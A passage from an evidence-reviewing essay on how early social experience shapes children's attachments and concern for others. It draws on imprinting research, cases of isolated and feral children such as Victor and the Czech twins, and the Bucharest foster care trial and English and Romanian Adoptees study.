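Human newborns, like chicks, have at least the inborn part of this process. They look longer at three dark patches placed like two eyes and a mouth than at other patterns, and *Face detection mechanisms* cites evidence of this bias within minutes of birth. Psychologists borrowed the two-process account from research on chicks to explain it. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a version in which one mechanism, Conspec, draws the baby's attention to faces and another, Conlern, learns to recognise them.

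Researchers dispute whether the newborn's bias is specific to faces. Newborns also prefer top-heavy patterns, which have more elements in the upper half than in the lower. By three months, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, only the preference for faces remains, probably because the baby has seen so many faces by then. If newborns start with only a general preference for top-heavy patterns, their later preference for faces must depend even more on their surroundings.

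The comparison works less well for attachment. A baby can't follow anyone, and usually takes months rather than hours to become attached to particular people. Most babies also become attached to several people, and many adopted children form new bonds well after infancy (a later section covers attachment theory). The bird experiments don't suggest that one early hour determines whom a child will love. Like the mice's preference for bedding they had shared, imprinting is poor evidence about compassion, but it is better evidence about how a general drive can acquire a particular object.

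A chick's genes build in an attraction to heads, faces and lifelike motion, and a memory for whatever the chick then stays near, so they don't need to specify a hen in detail. This attraction is loose enough to include polecats, and it is safe only because the first animal a chick meets is nearly always its mother. Versace and de Bivort (2026), in *Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience*, point out that a newborn with an inborn liking for its mother's colours may approach the wrong object if that object shares them. In their model, animals reduce such errors by relying on several weak biases instead of one strong one. That would help a chick choose a hen over a box, but it can't help when there is no hen. A chick raised with only a box follows it because the chick's drive and memory are working normally, as they do in a farmyard chick.

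## What do feral and isolated children show?

Nobody can raise a child in isolation to see what it comes to care about, so the closest human evidence comes from children whose families hid, confined or abandoned them. The records mostly concern language and intelligence, which doctors and psychologists could test. But some observers also noted whom the children liked, whether they helped anyone, and how they behaved after hurting somebody.

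The table lists the main cases, roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Several of the ages are estimates.

| Child | Age when isolated | Human company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech twins | 18 months to 7 years | each other, a hostile stepmother, a father who was often away | average intelligence, close bonds with a foster family, later families of their own |
| Isabelle (Ohio) | infancy to 6½ years | her mother, who could not hear or speak | normal for her age within two years |
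| Anna (Pennsylvania) | 5½ months to nearly 6 years | a mother who did little more than feed her | abilities of a child of about 2½ when she died at 10 |
| Genie (California) | 20 months to 13 years | a violent father and very little else | many words but little grammar, some attachments, later decline |
| Victor (France) | perhaps 4 or 5 to 11 or 12 years | none that anyone recorded | never learned to speak, lived with a carer until he died at about 40 |
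| Oxana Malaya (Ukraine) | about 3 to 8 years | neglectful parents nearby, and dogs | speaks, but grew up in institutions |

A newborn left entirely alone dies, so somebody must have looked after each of these children for a while. None of the cases can therefore show what a person who had never had human contact would value.

### The Czech twins

The best evidence concerns identical twin boys born in Czechoslovakia in 1960. *Severe Deprivation in Twins* (Koluchova, 1972) reports that their mother died soon after the birth and that they spent most of their first 18 months in children's homes, where they developed normally. They then lived for five and a half years with their father and a stepmother, who kept them in an unheated closet and often locked them in the cellar. She forbade the other four children in the house to talk to them. Both adults beat the twins, who often went hungry. When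 the authorities removed them at age seven, they had rickets, could barely walk, and scored about as well as three-year-olds on tests.

In hospital the boys were equally friendly to all adults, which Koluchova considered typical of deprived children. With other children they were immature and uncontrolled. In 1969 two unmarried sisters took them in, and over the next two years the boys formed deep bonds with their new family. On Koluchova's first visit she had to reassure them that she hadn't come to take them away. They called their stepmother "that unkind lady".

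*Koluchova's twins* (1976), a *British Medical Journal* editorial, reports that by 14 the twins had IQs of 100 and seemed cheerful and popular, though still anxious about their past. *Jarmila Koluchová* (2022), Alena Plháková's obituary of the psychologist, adds that both men have stable families, with children and grandchildren, according to Koluchova's daughter, who has kept in occasional touch with them. A man who cared about nobody would be unlikely to have a stable family, though having one isn't a measure of his values.

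At her trial, the stepmother said the boys had been defective from birth. Their recovery is strong evidence against this, since their mental age rose by three years in 15 months. For most of the other children in the table, nobody has been able to rule out an earlier disability.

The editorial suggests that the reasonable care the twins received as babies, and having each other for company, may have protected them. Koluchova also thought a single child would have fared worse. She later followed 100 children who had gone to foster families, and concluded in *Some Results of Long-Term Research Observations of Foster-Families* (2003) that the effects of deprivation were much more reversible than experts had believed in 1970. The twins' recovery therefore looks less like a fluke, although most of those children had presumably been less severely deprived.

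### Isabelle, Anna and Genie

Davis (1947), in *Final Note on a Case of Extreme Isolation*, compares two American girls of almost the same age, both hidden away because their mothers were unmarried. Isabelle had spent most of her time in a dark room with her mother, who communicated with her by gestures. When outsiders discovered her in 1938, she reacted to strangers, especially men, with fear and hostility. Specialists gave her intensive training, starting with speech. A year and a half after her discovery, Davis met her and found her bright and cheerful. When she was 14, her teachers said she took part in school activities as normally as other children. Her hostility evidently didn't last, but Davis doesn't say whether she was kind or honest.

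Anna lived in an attic-like room on her grandfather's farm. Her mother fed her almost nothing but cow's milk, seldom moved her, and apparently never paid her any friendly attention. At nearly six she couldn't walk or talk, and she was so apathetic that observers weren't sure she could hear. She made slow progress over the next four and a half years, then died of jaundice. The last report from her school mentions that she loved a doll and would try to help other children. It doesn't describe the help, and a single remark is weak evidence. But if it is accurate, a child who has had almost no affection for years can still develop some wish to help others, even when she can barely hold a conversation.

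Davis could not determine why Anna did so much worse than Isabelle. Anna's mother had an IQ of 50, so Anna may have inherited a disability. But she also never received the expert teaching that Isabelle did.

Genie, whose name is also a pseudonym, was 13 when the authorities found her in 1970. Her father had kept her in a locked room for more than eleven years, usually strapped to a child's toilet or tied up in a crib, and had forbidden anyone to interact with her. Researchers mainly studied her language, which never became normal, but her interest in people recovered further. She grew attached to several adults who looked after her. When an earthquake frightened her a few months after her rescue, she ran to hospital cooks she had befriended. She was slower to learn about property, and would take things she liked from strangers. After 1975 she passed through a series of foster homes, some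 of them abusive, and lost much of the speech she had gained, so her first 13 years alone can't explain her condition as an adult.

### Victor and the unjust punishment

In 1799, hunters in southern France caught a naked boy who looked about 11 or 12. Local people had seen him in the woods more than five years earlier. Jean Itard, a young doctor at the institution for the deaf in Paris, inferred that the boy had been alone for about seven years. Itard named him Victor and taught him for several years, while a governess, Madame Guérin, cared for him. Itard's reports of 1801 and 1806, republished in *Mémoire et rapport sur Victor de l'Aveyron* (2011), contain far more about moral feelings than the records of the other children.

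At first Victor approached people only when he needed something. He parted without regret from an old peasant who had brought him to Paris and treated him like a son. A few years later he ran away, and the police held him for two weeks. When Madame Guérin came to collect him, he fainted briefly, then shrieked with joy. After her husband fell ill, Victor kept setting his place at dinner every day. He did so again on the day her husband died, but when he saw how much this upset her, he put the things away and never set that place again. In his rages he sometimes bit or scratched her, but afterwards he would ask to kiss the arm or hand he had bitten.

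Itard acknowledged the limits of this progress. He thought Victor was still essentially selfish, eager to help only when it required no sacrifice, and had not yet learned pity. Victor sometimes seemed to share Madame Guérin's sadness, but Itard attributed this to imitation, as when a small child cries because its mother is crying.

Victor also stole food, openly until Itard began punishing him and then in secret. Itard responded by stealing from him, snatching fruit out of his hands or emptying his pockets, and Victor stopped stealing. But Itard realised that Victor might only be afraid of losing more food. He decided to test whether the boy had a sense of justice by punishing him when he had done nothing wrong.

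Itard chose a day when Victor had worked well for more than two hours and plainly expected praise. He suddenly looked furious, threw the boy's notebooks and cards around the room, and dragged him towards a dark closet that he had sometimes used as a prison. Victor went along quietly until he was almost at the door, then braced his hands and feet against the frame. When Itard tried to lift him, Victor fought back, red with anger, and after several minutes bit Itard's hand hard enough to leave deep marks. Itard was delighted, because Victor had never resisted a punishment he deserved, and he considered the bite "incontestable" proof that the boy could tell justice from injustice.

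That conclusion is much too strong. Victor expected a reward and got violence, and a person can be angry about that without a sense of what he deserves. He had probably learned to expect the closet when he did something wrong, so the punishments he accepted were likely to be both deserved and predictable, while this one was neither. He may also have submitted to the earlier ones out of fear, since Itard had once held him out of a fourth-floor window to cure his tantrums.

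Victor also fought over things that had little to do with justice. By Itard's account, Victor bit his caretakers when he first came to Paris and flew into a rage when they tried to put him in a lukewarm bath. In the experiment, he bit Itard only after Itard had used all his strength to lift him. Itard ran the experiment only once. He planned it, carried it out and interpreted it himself, and he got the result he hoped for. He could have compared how Victor reacted to the experiment with how he reacted to a punishment that was deserved but unexpected.

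Even if Victor recognised an injustice, it was one done to himself. To learn whether he cared about fairness to others, Itard would have had to let him see someone else punished undeservedly.

Itard had also hoped that Victor would learn to love at puberty. Victor developed strong sexual desires but seemed to have no idea what they were for. He would sit beside a woman and pinch her hands and arms, then irritably push her away and try another. Itard blamed Victor's lack of education. If he was right, Victor's sexual drive had matured without acquiring an object. That would fit the bird experiments, in which early companions influence whom a bird later courts.

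But isolation may not have been Victor's only problem, or even his main one. Before Itard began teaching him, the psychiatrist Philippe Pinel had compared Victor with children in a Paris asylum and concluded that he had the same incurable intellectual disability. Some later writers have suspected autism. His family might have abandoned him because he was already disabled, in which case his disability could explain both his isolation and his slow progress.

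### Cases to doubt or discard

Oxana Malaya's parents drank heavily and neglected her, and she reportedly spent about five years living mostly with dogs. When the authorities took her away in 1991, she ran on all fours and barked. As an adult she told a television interviewer that being called a "dog girl" offended her and that she dreamed of finding her mother, so she evidently cares about respect and family. But she had lived with people for her first few years, and her parents' house was nearby throughout. Most of what the public knows about her comes from journalists who met her long afterwards, and nobody recorded how much time she spent with people.

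The story of Amala and Kamala should not count as evidence. Joseph Singh, a clergyman who ran an orphanage in Bengal, claimed that wolves had raised the two girls, and nobody independently confirmed it. In 1926 he wrote that a man living in the jungle had given them to him, but he later said he had taken them from the wolves' den himself. The French surgeon Serge Aroles spent four years using archives to check reports of feral children and concluded that the story was a hoax. There are no eyewitness accounts of wild animals feeding human children.

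Kaspar Hauser was about 16 when he appeared in Nuremberg in 1828. He said he had grown up alone in a dark cell, living on bread and water, but his word was the only evidence for this. He could walk and write his name. He carried a letter whose writer claimed to have taught him reading, writing and religion, which is hard to reconcile with his story. Many people who knew him came to think he was a liar. Nobody knows what his childhood was like, though it may have been terrible.

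Such stories still spread easily. In 2017 newspapers reported that a girl in India had been living with monkeys. A police superintendent said she had been with them since birth, which Snopes (2017) called pure speculation. According to the Press Herald, a forestry official said she had been found by a roadside, and a constable who helped rescue her said there were no monkeys around. *'Stranger Things Have Happened in India'*, an earlier report in the Los Angeles Times, describes a journalist's search for a wolf boy. Two men told him the same story almost word for word, but the one who said he had found the boy wasn't sure how long ago.

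Aroles accepted only one of the reports he examined, which dated from 1304 to 1954. It concerned Marie-Angélique Le Blanc, who lived wild in France for ten years and later learned to read and write. She was nine when she went into the woods, so her recovery provides little evidence about children isolated in infancy.

### Why did some children recover?

The twins and Isabelle left isolation at six or seven and recovered, while Genie left it at 13 and did not. This would make sense if social development had a sensitive period that ended between those ages. Davis, writing long before Genie's case, guessed that isolation until 15, and perhaps even until ten, would prevent a full recovery. But Genie had also been confined for about twice as long, mostly tied up and alone. A doctor who saw her as a baby had suspected an intellectual disability, and she later lost the stable home that the twins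 kept. Anna's case fits the age explanation poorly, because she was rescued at a younger age than Isabelle or the twins and did far worse.

Whether a child had company fits the pattern better. Each twin had his brother and Isabelle had her mother, while Anna, Genie and Victor had no friendly companion. In 1801, Itard similarly attributed Le Blanc's recovery to a companion who had lived with her in the woods. Perhaps one friendly companion is enough to preserve a child's social motives. But the twins shared the same genes and treatment, so they are better counted as one case. That leaves five cases and two recoveries, and both recoveries would fall on the two cases with company one time in ten by chance alone. All three children who did badly may also have had a disability to begin with.

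Hunger, lack of exercise and, in several cases, violence could also have harmed the children's development. There was no comparison child who experienced the same hunger and violence but had normal social contact. Researchers need larger groups to separate the effects of these conditions from those of isolation.

The observers also had reasons to want particular results. The New York Review of Books recounts that intellectuals of Victor's time hoped a child like him would settle how much of human morality came from society, and that Itard wanted to prove Pinel wrong. Koluchova helped prepare Czechoslovakia's 1973 law on foster care, so the twins' success supported her cause, although repeated tests and a criminal trial provided some check on her account. Nobody knows how many similar children died in confinement or recovered without anyone writing about them.

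Still, these children were in a terrible state when they were found, and isolation probably contributed to it. The twins and Isabelle show that a child can recover from most of the damage, at least if found by the age of six or seven. Even Anna and Victor, who recovered much less, came to like some of the people around them, so the wish for company may survive conditions that prevent a child from learning to speak. There is much less evidence about pity and fairness, and almost all of it comes from Itard. The cases support the claim that children need some kind of social environment, but they can't show how much of the harm came from lack of company and how much from hunger, violence or an earlier disability.

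## What happened when orphanage infants were randomly assigned to foster families?

Most orphanage studies share a weakness with the cases of Anna and Victor, because the children may have had problems before the deprivation began. Parents may be more likely to give up a sick baby, and adoptive families may choose the healthiest children, so those who leave an institution can already differ from those who stay. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care, addressed this weakness by drawing lots to decide which children went to foster families.

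### How the trial worked

The project began in 2001 at the invitation of Romania's secretary of state for child protection, according to BBRF's *Abandoned Romanian Children Placed With Foster Families Fared Better Than Peers* (2023). Tens of thousands of Romanian children were living in institutions, and the government wanted evidence on where to place them. Most of the children in the study were what Aeon calls social orphans, meaning that their parents had handed them over to the state.

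*Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers screened 187 children and excluded 51 for medical reasons such as genetic syndromes. That left 136 children, aged 6 to 31 months, from all six of Bucharest's institutions for young children. The researchers drew names from a hat to assign 68 to foster families and 68 to "care as usual", which at first generally meant staying in the institution. The two groups started out alike in age, birth weight, developmental level and behaviour problems. The researchers also recruited, for comparison, 72 children of similar ages who had never lived in an institution.

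Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the team had to create it. *Signs of reactive attachment disorder and disinhibited social engagement disorder* (Humphreys, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team recruited 56 families, gave them regular support from social workers, and encouraged them to grow attached to the children and commit to them for the long term. The trial therefore tested unusually good foster care.

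The orphanage children were randomly assigned to foster families, but children were not randomly assigned to orphanages. The children from the community had different parents, and their mothers may have had healthier pregnancies. If they do better than the orphanage children, the orphanage may be only part of the reason. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups of 68 is much stronger evidence.

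That comparison has become less clear over the years because the researchers had a policy of leaving all decisions about where children lived to the Romanian authorities. Children in the care-as-usual group could be adopted, go back to their parents or enter the state's own foster care once it existed. Some foster placements also broke down. By age 12, only six of the care-as-usual children had spent their whole lives in institutions. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that the share of life spent in an institution ranged from 4 to 100 percent across the two groups.

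The researchers compare the children according to their original assignment, whatever happened to them later. Difficult children are probably more likely to lose a foster family, so comparing children who stayed in families with those who didn't would partly mean comparing easy children with difficult ones. But moves between settings shrink the measured effect. Suppose living with a family lowers a problem score by 10 points. If 90 percent of the foster group and 60 percent of the other group are living with families when they are tested, the group averages will differ by only 3 points. By adolescence, the trial mostly compares children who joined a family before they were three with children who joined one later, if at all.

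### Was it right to leave half the children behind?

The researchers expected foster care to be better but left half the children without it. In 2006 Douglas Wassenaar asked why the original protocol had made no provision for transferring children. Joseph Fins takes up that question in The Hastings Center's *Orphans to History*, and his criticism was harsher. The Hastings Center's *Romanian Orphans Study*, a reply by the bioethicist Joseph Millum, quotes Fins's worry that the children had been "exploited, even sacrificed, for a scientific end".

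Millum and Emanuel defended the trial in *The Ethics of International Research with Abandoned Children* (2007). They accepted that researchers may be tempted to use abandoned children for convenience, because these children can't consent and have no clear guardian looking after their interests. They proposed enrolling such children only in research no riskier than everyday life, and judged that none of the project's tests was likely to hurt anyone. The trial's investigators stress that foster care was scarcely available when they started, and that taking part never affected the authorities' decisions about where a child should live.

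These are good answers to the charge that the trial made some children worse off. Without it, most of the 136 would probably have stayed where they were, at least for a while. It is harder to say what the researchers owed the second group of 68 after seeing the first group improve. They had shown they could find families for children in Bucharest, and under their non-interference policy they left it to the state to find more.

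### Attachment and friendliness to strangers

At 42 months old, the children in foster care were more often securely attached than those in care as usual. Researchers assessed attachment by watching how each child behaved when a caregiver left the room and came back.

At 16, that advantage was hard to find. In *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025) asked 93 of the adolescents to make up stories from lists of words, for example about a maths test that had gone badly. Raters scored each story from 1 to 7 on how far its characters noticed the trouble and helped. The foster group averaged 3.79 and the care-as-usual group 3.60, a difference that could easily be chance. Adolescents who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.15. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and a story is an indirect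 measure of what someone expects from real people.

The stories did correlate with the quality of care the adolescents had received at ages 8 and 12, but not at 30 or 42 months. This suggests that later caregivers can revise what a child learned from earlier ones. However, the researchers rated the earlier care from videotapes and the later care from overall judgements by staff who knew the families, so the correlation may have appeared only at the later ages because those ratings were better.

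Other differences lasted longer. When the children were 12, Humphreys and colleagues asked their caregivers about signs of disinhibited social engagement, such as being overfamiliar with strangers or willing to leave with one. On a scale from 0 to 10, the care-as-usual group averaged 1.81, the foster group 0.92 and the community children 0.14. The researchers also asked about signs of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child seldom seeks comfort or responds to it. On a scale from 0 to 24, the same groups averaged 4.28, 1.75 and 0.47. Eight years after the trial formally ended, foster care had closed about half of the gap between the care-as-usual group and the community children on the first measure, and more than half on the second.

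Overfamiliarity with strangers doesn't always go with callousness. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) describe a clinical sample of 20 children with attachment problems in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*. All 15 children with both attachment disorders had callous-unemotional traits, but none of the five with only the disinhibited type did. But the sample is tiny, and among Romanian children adopted into English families, those still overfamiliar as adults scored higher on these traits.

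### Intelligence, mood and everyday skills

In 2023 Lucy King and colleagues combined nearly twenty years of results, comprising more than 7,000 observations. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Study Highlights Long-Term Benefits of Family-Based Care Following Institutional Care* (2023), foster care improved IQ and physical growth, and reduced both attachment disorders and internalising symptoms, which include anxiety and depression. Tumolo's *Children With Early Severe Deprivation Benefit From High-Quality Foster Care* reports that IQ and the attachment disorders improved most, with standardised effects of 0.35 to 0.60. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, by Humphreys, King and colleagues, reports an advantage of 9 IQ points, or 0.6 standard deviations, at age 18. The benefits had appeared by 30 months and barely faded.

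The evidence is mixed on whether children did better if they joined a family sooner, as they should have if social development had a sharp sensitive period. BBRF reports that earlier placement helped IQ but made no difference to growth, and that its effect on psychiatric symptoms varied with the age at which researchers measured them. At 12, children placed before the age of two had somewhat fewer signs of reactive attachment disorder than those placed later (1.07 against 2.33), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The two groups did not differ in disinhibited behaviour.

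These comparisons can't rule out a sensitive period. All the foster children had spent at least their first six months without a family, and nearly all had one by 33 months, so the comparisons could not have detected a period that ended at three months or at five years. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the age of placement or how stable it was. Children who stayed with their original foster family did better than those who moved, especially in adolescence, but troubled children may also have been harder for families to keep.

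Irritability is closer to character than IQ is. For *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, Niu, Buzzell and colleagues (2024) asked 16-year-olds and their caregivers six questions about anger and temper, scored out of 12. The care-as-usual group averaged 3.82, the foster group 2.59 and the community group 1.29. The estimated effect of foster care was 0.40 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.78, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to large. The foster and care-as-usual groups had been equally prone to negative emotion as toddlers, and age at placement again made no difference. A short temper makes it harder to treat people well, though an irritable person may still regret treating them badly.

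*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the benefits of foster care extended to practical skills at about age 18. The foster group communicated, got along with people and looked after themselves about as well as a typical 15-year-old, and the care-as-usual group did so about as well as a typical 12-year-old. Both groups were well behind young people who had never lived in an institution.

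### Did foster care make children less callous?

*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) reports caregivers' ratings of callous-unemotional traits, the project's closest measure of values, for 95 of the randomised children and 50 community children. The children's average age was 12 years and 9 months. Those who had started life in institutions scored higher on average, and Pasalich and colleagues note that this group's mean was above 21 points, a suggested threshold for elevated traits when parents do the rating.

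The randomised comparison is harder to interpret. The foster group and the care-as-usual group did not differ significantly in average score, but children in care as usual were 7.2 times more likely to score more than two standard deviations above the sample's mean. The benefit of foster care was larger for boys than for girls. Oddly, a history of institutional care was associated with higher average scores but not with a significantly higher chance of passing that cut-off.

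All this could be true at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 7 of 48 children in care as usual score above the cut-off, compared with 1 of 47 in foster care and 1 of 50 in the community.

| Group | Above the cut-off | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care as usual | 7 of 48 | 15% |
| Foster care | 1 of 47 | 2% |
| Both institutional groups together | 8 of 95 | 8% |
| Community | 1 of 50 | 2% |

Children in care as usual are then about seven times as likely as those in foster care to score high on callousness. If the six extra high scorers in care as usual each scored 15 points higher than they otherwise would have, their group's average would rise by less than 2 points, which is probably too little for a study of this size to detect. Pooling the two institutional groups to compare them with the community children also obscures much of the high rate in care as usual, because the low rate in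 foster care brings the combined rate down. The remaining difference, 8 percent against 2 percent, could well be due to chance.

So the findings don't contradict each other, and it would make sense for deprivation to affect some children severely and leave most of them much as they would have been. But a ratio like this depends heavily on a few children. In the example, if one fewer child in care as usual and one more in foster care had passed the cut-off, the ratio would drop from about seven to about three. The real counts must also have been small. If scores followed a bell curve, only about three of the 145 children would be above a cut-off that high, and even if the curve is lopsided there can't have been many.

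The doubt grows because researchers could analyse averages or use a cut-off, and include all the children or only the boys, which gave them several chances to find something striking. Boys may really have benefited more, since they tend to score a little higher on these traits and so their scores have more room to fall. But with fewer than a hundred randomised children, split by sex and again by group, it is also easy to miss an effect in girls.

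The result still deserves some weight. The children were assigned to the groups at random, the two groups had been raised differently since the children were toddlers, and foster care also helped with attachment and temper. It is fairly likely that foster care made some boys less callous than they would otherwise have been. There is much less reason to believe the figure of seven, or to conclude that girls didn't benefit.

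#### Comfort or warmth?

The researchers had also observed the children with their caregivers at 42 months. For boys, how well the caregiver responded to distress statistically explained the effect of foster care, but the caregiver's warmth did not. Perhaps a boy who gets help when he cries learns that people respond to distress, and he may later respond to it in others.

But nobody assigned caregivers to be more or less responsive. Some boys may show distress in ways that make adults want to help, and those same boys may grow up to show more feeling. Warmth and responsiveness also tend to go together, and in a small sample one can be statistically significant and the other not, even if both matter. *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous-unemotional traits* found that both mattered in a different group of young children. The risk of these traits was higher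 when a mother was low in both sensitivity to distress and positive regard for her child.

In that study, the same maternal behaviour predicted whether children were securely attached, but attachment was not related to callousness. If this is right, the comfort a child receives can affect his concern for others without working through his bond with the person who gives it. However, Pasalich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) in which insecurely attached people had more callous and psychopathic traits.

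#### What a high score means

Children may have high scores for different reasons. Pasalich and colleagues distinguish children who feel little to begin with, largely for genetic reasons, from children who react strongly but have learned to switch their feelings off after abuse or neglect. Both can look cold. If many of the Bucharest children were of the second kind, deprivation had taught them to hide or suppress their concern for others, and the drives behind that concern might have been intact. They would then resemble the isolated mice that kept their distance out of fear.

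The ratings also have a simpler weakness: they came from adults who knew where the child lived. A foster mother who has spent ten years with a boy may notice remorse that a staff member would miss, or she may just describe him more kindly. In the study of Romanian children adopted into English families, the parents' ratings of them at 15 were above the threshold for elevated traits, but the adolescents' own ratings were not. The parents may have seen traits their children wouldn't admit to, or they may have rated them higher because they expected to see those traits.

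Tulane University's press release, *Don't want to raise a psychopath*, calls the Bucharest trial the first to show that an intervention can prevent the precursors of psychopathy. "Precursors" is a strong word because, as Pasalich and colleagues point out, callous-unemotional traits in childhood can change and don't necessarily lead to psychopathy. Their review of 22 studies found only one other randomised trial, in which adolescents in American foster care took a six-week course in compassion. The course had no significant effect on how callous they said they were, but taking a six-week course at 14 is hardly comparable to joining a new family at age two.

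The simplest way to firm up the finding would be to ask the same people again. They are now in their twenties and many are still taking part, but recent follow-ups have mostly measured other things. The studies from 2025 and 2026 cover expectations of support, everyday skills and physical health. Mens and colleagues found that at 22, two decades after random assignment, the foster group had larger waists and a higher body mass index than the care-as-usual group. SRCD's *Effects of Early Adversity Last Into Young Adulthood*, a conference session on the group at about 21, covers self-control, brain activity and brain structure. None of this work includes a new measure of guilt or empathy, so it remains unknown whether the boys who seemed less callous at 12 became men who care more about other people.

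## Which effects of orphanage life last into adulthood after adoption?

After Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in December 1989, British families began adopting children from Romania's institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study enrolled 165 Romanian children who had arrived in Britain between 1990 and 1992, aged from two weeks to 43 months. Its comparison group was 52 British-born adoptees who had joined their families before six months of age and had never suffered deprivation. The researchers assessed both groups at 6, 11 and 15, and about three-quarters of them again at 22 to 25. Unlike the Bucharest team, they also measured callousness in adulthood.

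*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) describes the institutions as extremely unhygienic and short of food, with little personal care or activity for the children. The adoptive families were mostly well off and stable, and only one adoption broke down. So for most of these children, severe deprivation ended at a known date and good care followed.

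### How good is the natural experiment?

The fall of the regime made the length of each child's stay in an institution roughly random. Most of the children had entered in the first weeks of life and could leave only once foreigners were able to adopt them, so how long a child stayed depended mainly on when he was born, not on how healthy or appealing he was. Rutter, Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2010), in *Deprivation-specific psychological patterns*, argue that this avoids the usual biases in who enters and leaves an institution. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that the average age at entry was about ten days, too early for most disabilities to have been the reason.

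Sonuga-Barke and colleagues also compared the Romanian children who had spent more than six months in an institution with those who had spent less. Low birthweight was more common among those who had stayed longer (33 percent versus 22 percent), but the difference could be due to chance, and adjusting for birthweight did not change the results. The groups also did not differ in a small set of genes that affect the risk of developmental problems. If anything, the children who had stayed longest may have been unusually hardy, because by some estimates 40 percent of the children in these institutions died each winter.

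The study still lacks some advantages of random assignment. The researchers knew little about the mothers' pregnancies, and adopters may have preferred some children to others. The study also had no comparison group that stayed in Romania so, unlike the Bucharest trial, it can't measure how much adoption helped. Like other orphanage studies, it can't separate the effects of how long deprivation lasted from the effects of when it happened.

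### The six-month threshold

The researchers divide the Romanian children into those who had less than six months of deprivation and those who had more, because earlier analyses found that risk rose sharply between six and twelve months. The 67 children with less than six months did about as well as the British adoptees on most measures at most ages. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* describes the raised risk as almost entirely restricted to the 98 children with more than six months.

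Six months in an orphanage may still be harmful. Of the 67 children in the lower group, 21 had come straight from their families and had never lived in an institution, so the evidence about short stays comes from only 46 children. Harm could also build up gradually and become noticeable only after some months, which would produce a threshold in the results even if no sensitive period began or ended at that age.

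| In their early twenties | British adoptees | Romanian adoptees, under 6 months | Romanian adoptees, over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| No qualification above GCSE (exams taken at about 16) | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| Used mental health services between 15 and 23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |
| Symptoms of depression and anxiety, average number reported by parents | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |

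The middle group did somewhat worse than the British adoptees on three of the four measures. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the group had about 50 people by this age, so the study could easily have missed a mild effect.

### What lasted and what faded

Autistic-like features, disinhibited social engagement, inattention with overactivity, and an IQ below 80 were all much more common among the children with more than six months of deprivation. The researchers called the most severe autistic-like cases "quasi-autism", partly because these children approached other people unusually freely and seemed to be improving. But the autistic-like features persisted into adulthood, as did the disinhibited behaviour and the inattention.

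Low IQ was the exception. It was far more common in the long-deprived group at ages 6 and 11, but by adulthood the proportion scoring below 80 no longer differed significantly from that of the British adoptees. The long-deprived group's average scores had still not fully caught up, at 91 for adults who were still disinhibited with strangers and 96 for those who weren't, compared with 103 for adoptees with little or no deprivation.

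Of the 72 long-deprived adoptees who took part as adults, 15 (21 percent) had been free of problems at every assessment. Another 18 had at least one problem every time, and the other 39 had problems at some ages but not at others. So even long deprivation doesn't damage everyone in a way these tests detect. The paper doesn't give the share of British adoptees who never crossed a threshold in four assessments, which makes it harder to judge how unusual the 15 are, since some people from ordinary homes would cross one too.

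Emotional problems followed a different course, with practically no difference between the groups at age 6. Colvert, Rutter and colleagues, in *Emotional difficulties in early adolescence following severe early deprivation*, found an increase among the Romanian adoptees by 11, and by their early twenties the long-deprived group had three to four times the rate of the others. Golm, Maughan and colleagues (2020), in *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety*, tested two explanations. In the first, a child who is inattentive or socially odd at 6 later struggles to keep a job and make close friends, and becomes depressed or anxious as a result. In the second, early deprivation leaves people more sensitive to stress, which does little harm until they leave a protective home. The data fitted the first explanation, while the results on stress were inconclusive.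 However, depression can also make people lose jobs and friends. Golm and colleagues took account of anxiety and depression at 15, but someone who first became depressed at 20 could have lost a job because of it.

### Do later experiences change the course?

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues conclude that the lasting effects "seem insusceptible to years of nurturance and support in adoptive families." A more recent analysis, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), is somewhat more hopeful. It examined how the Romanian adoptees' problems changed between age 11 and their early twenties. It combined bullying, stressful life events and psychological distress in the adoptive mother into one score for bad experiences. A second score recorded whether a child had received psychological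 therapy or special educational support by age 11.

Bad experiences did not predict how the problems developed once the analysis included professional help, sex, age and length of deprivation. Professional help predicted improvement in autistic-like features, inattention, disinhibited behaviour and IQ, but not better mental health in adulthood. Together, these factors explained only about 15 percent of the differences in how each of the four problems changed.

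Professional help may have been less effective than it appears, because children with severe symptoms are more likely to get help and also have more room to improve. Of the children with above-average autistic features at 11, 40 percent had received therapy, compared with 14 percent of the rest, and symptoms later declined mainly in the above-average group. Before the researchers adjusted for the other factors, bad experiences such as bullying were also associated with improvement in autistic features and inattention. These experiences are unlikely to have caused the improvement, and the link probably arose because the children with the most symptoms were having the hardest time. The link between professional help and improvement did hold among the children with more severe autistic features, which counts against severity as the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because severity varied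 within that group too.

Rutter and colleagues had already found that differences between adoptive homes had little effect up to age 15, although they thought researchers needed better ways to measure those homes. But the authorities had approved the adoptive parents, and more than 80 percent of the families were in the higher social classes. As with the twin studies, such a narrow range of homes can't show what a bad home would have done, or whether having a family mattered.

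### Friendly with everyone

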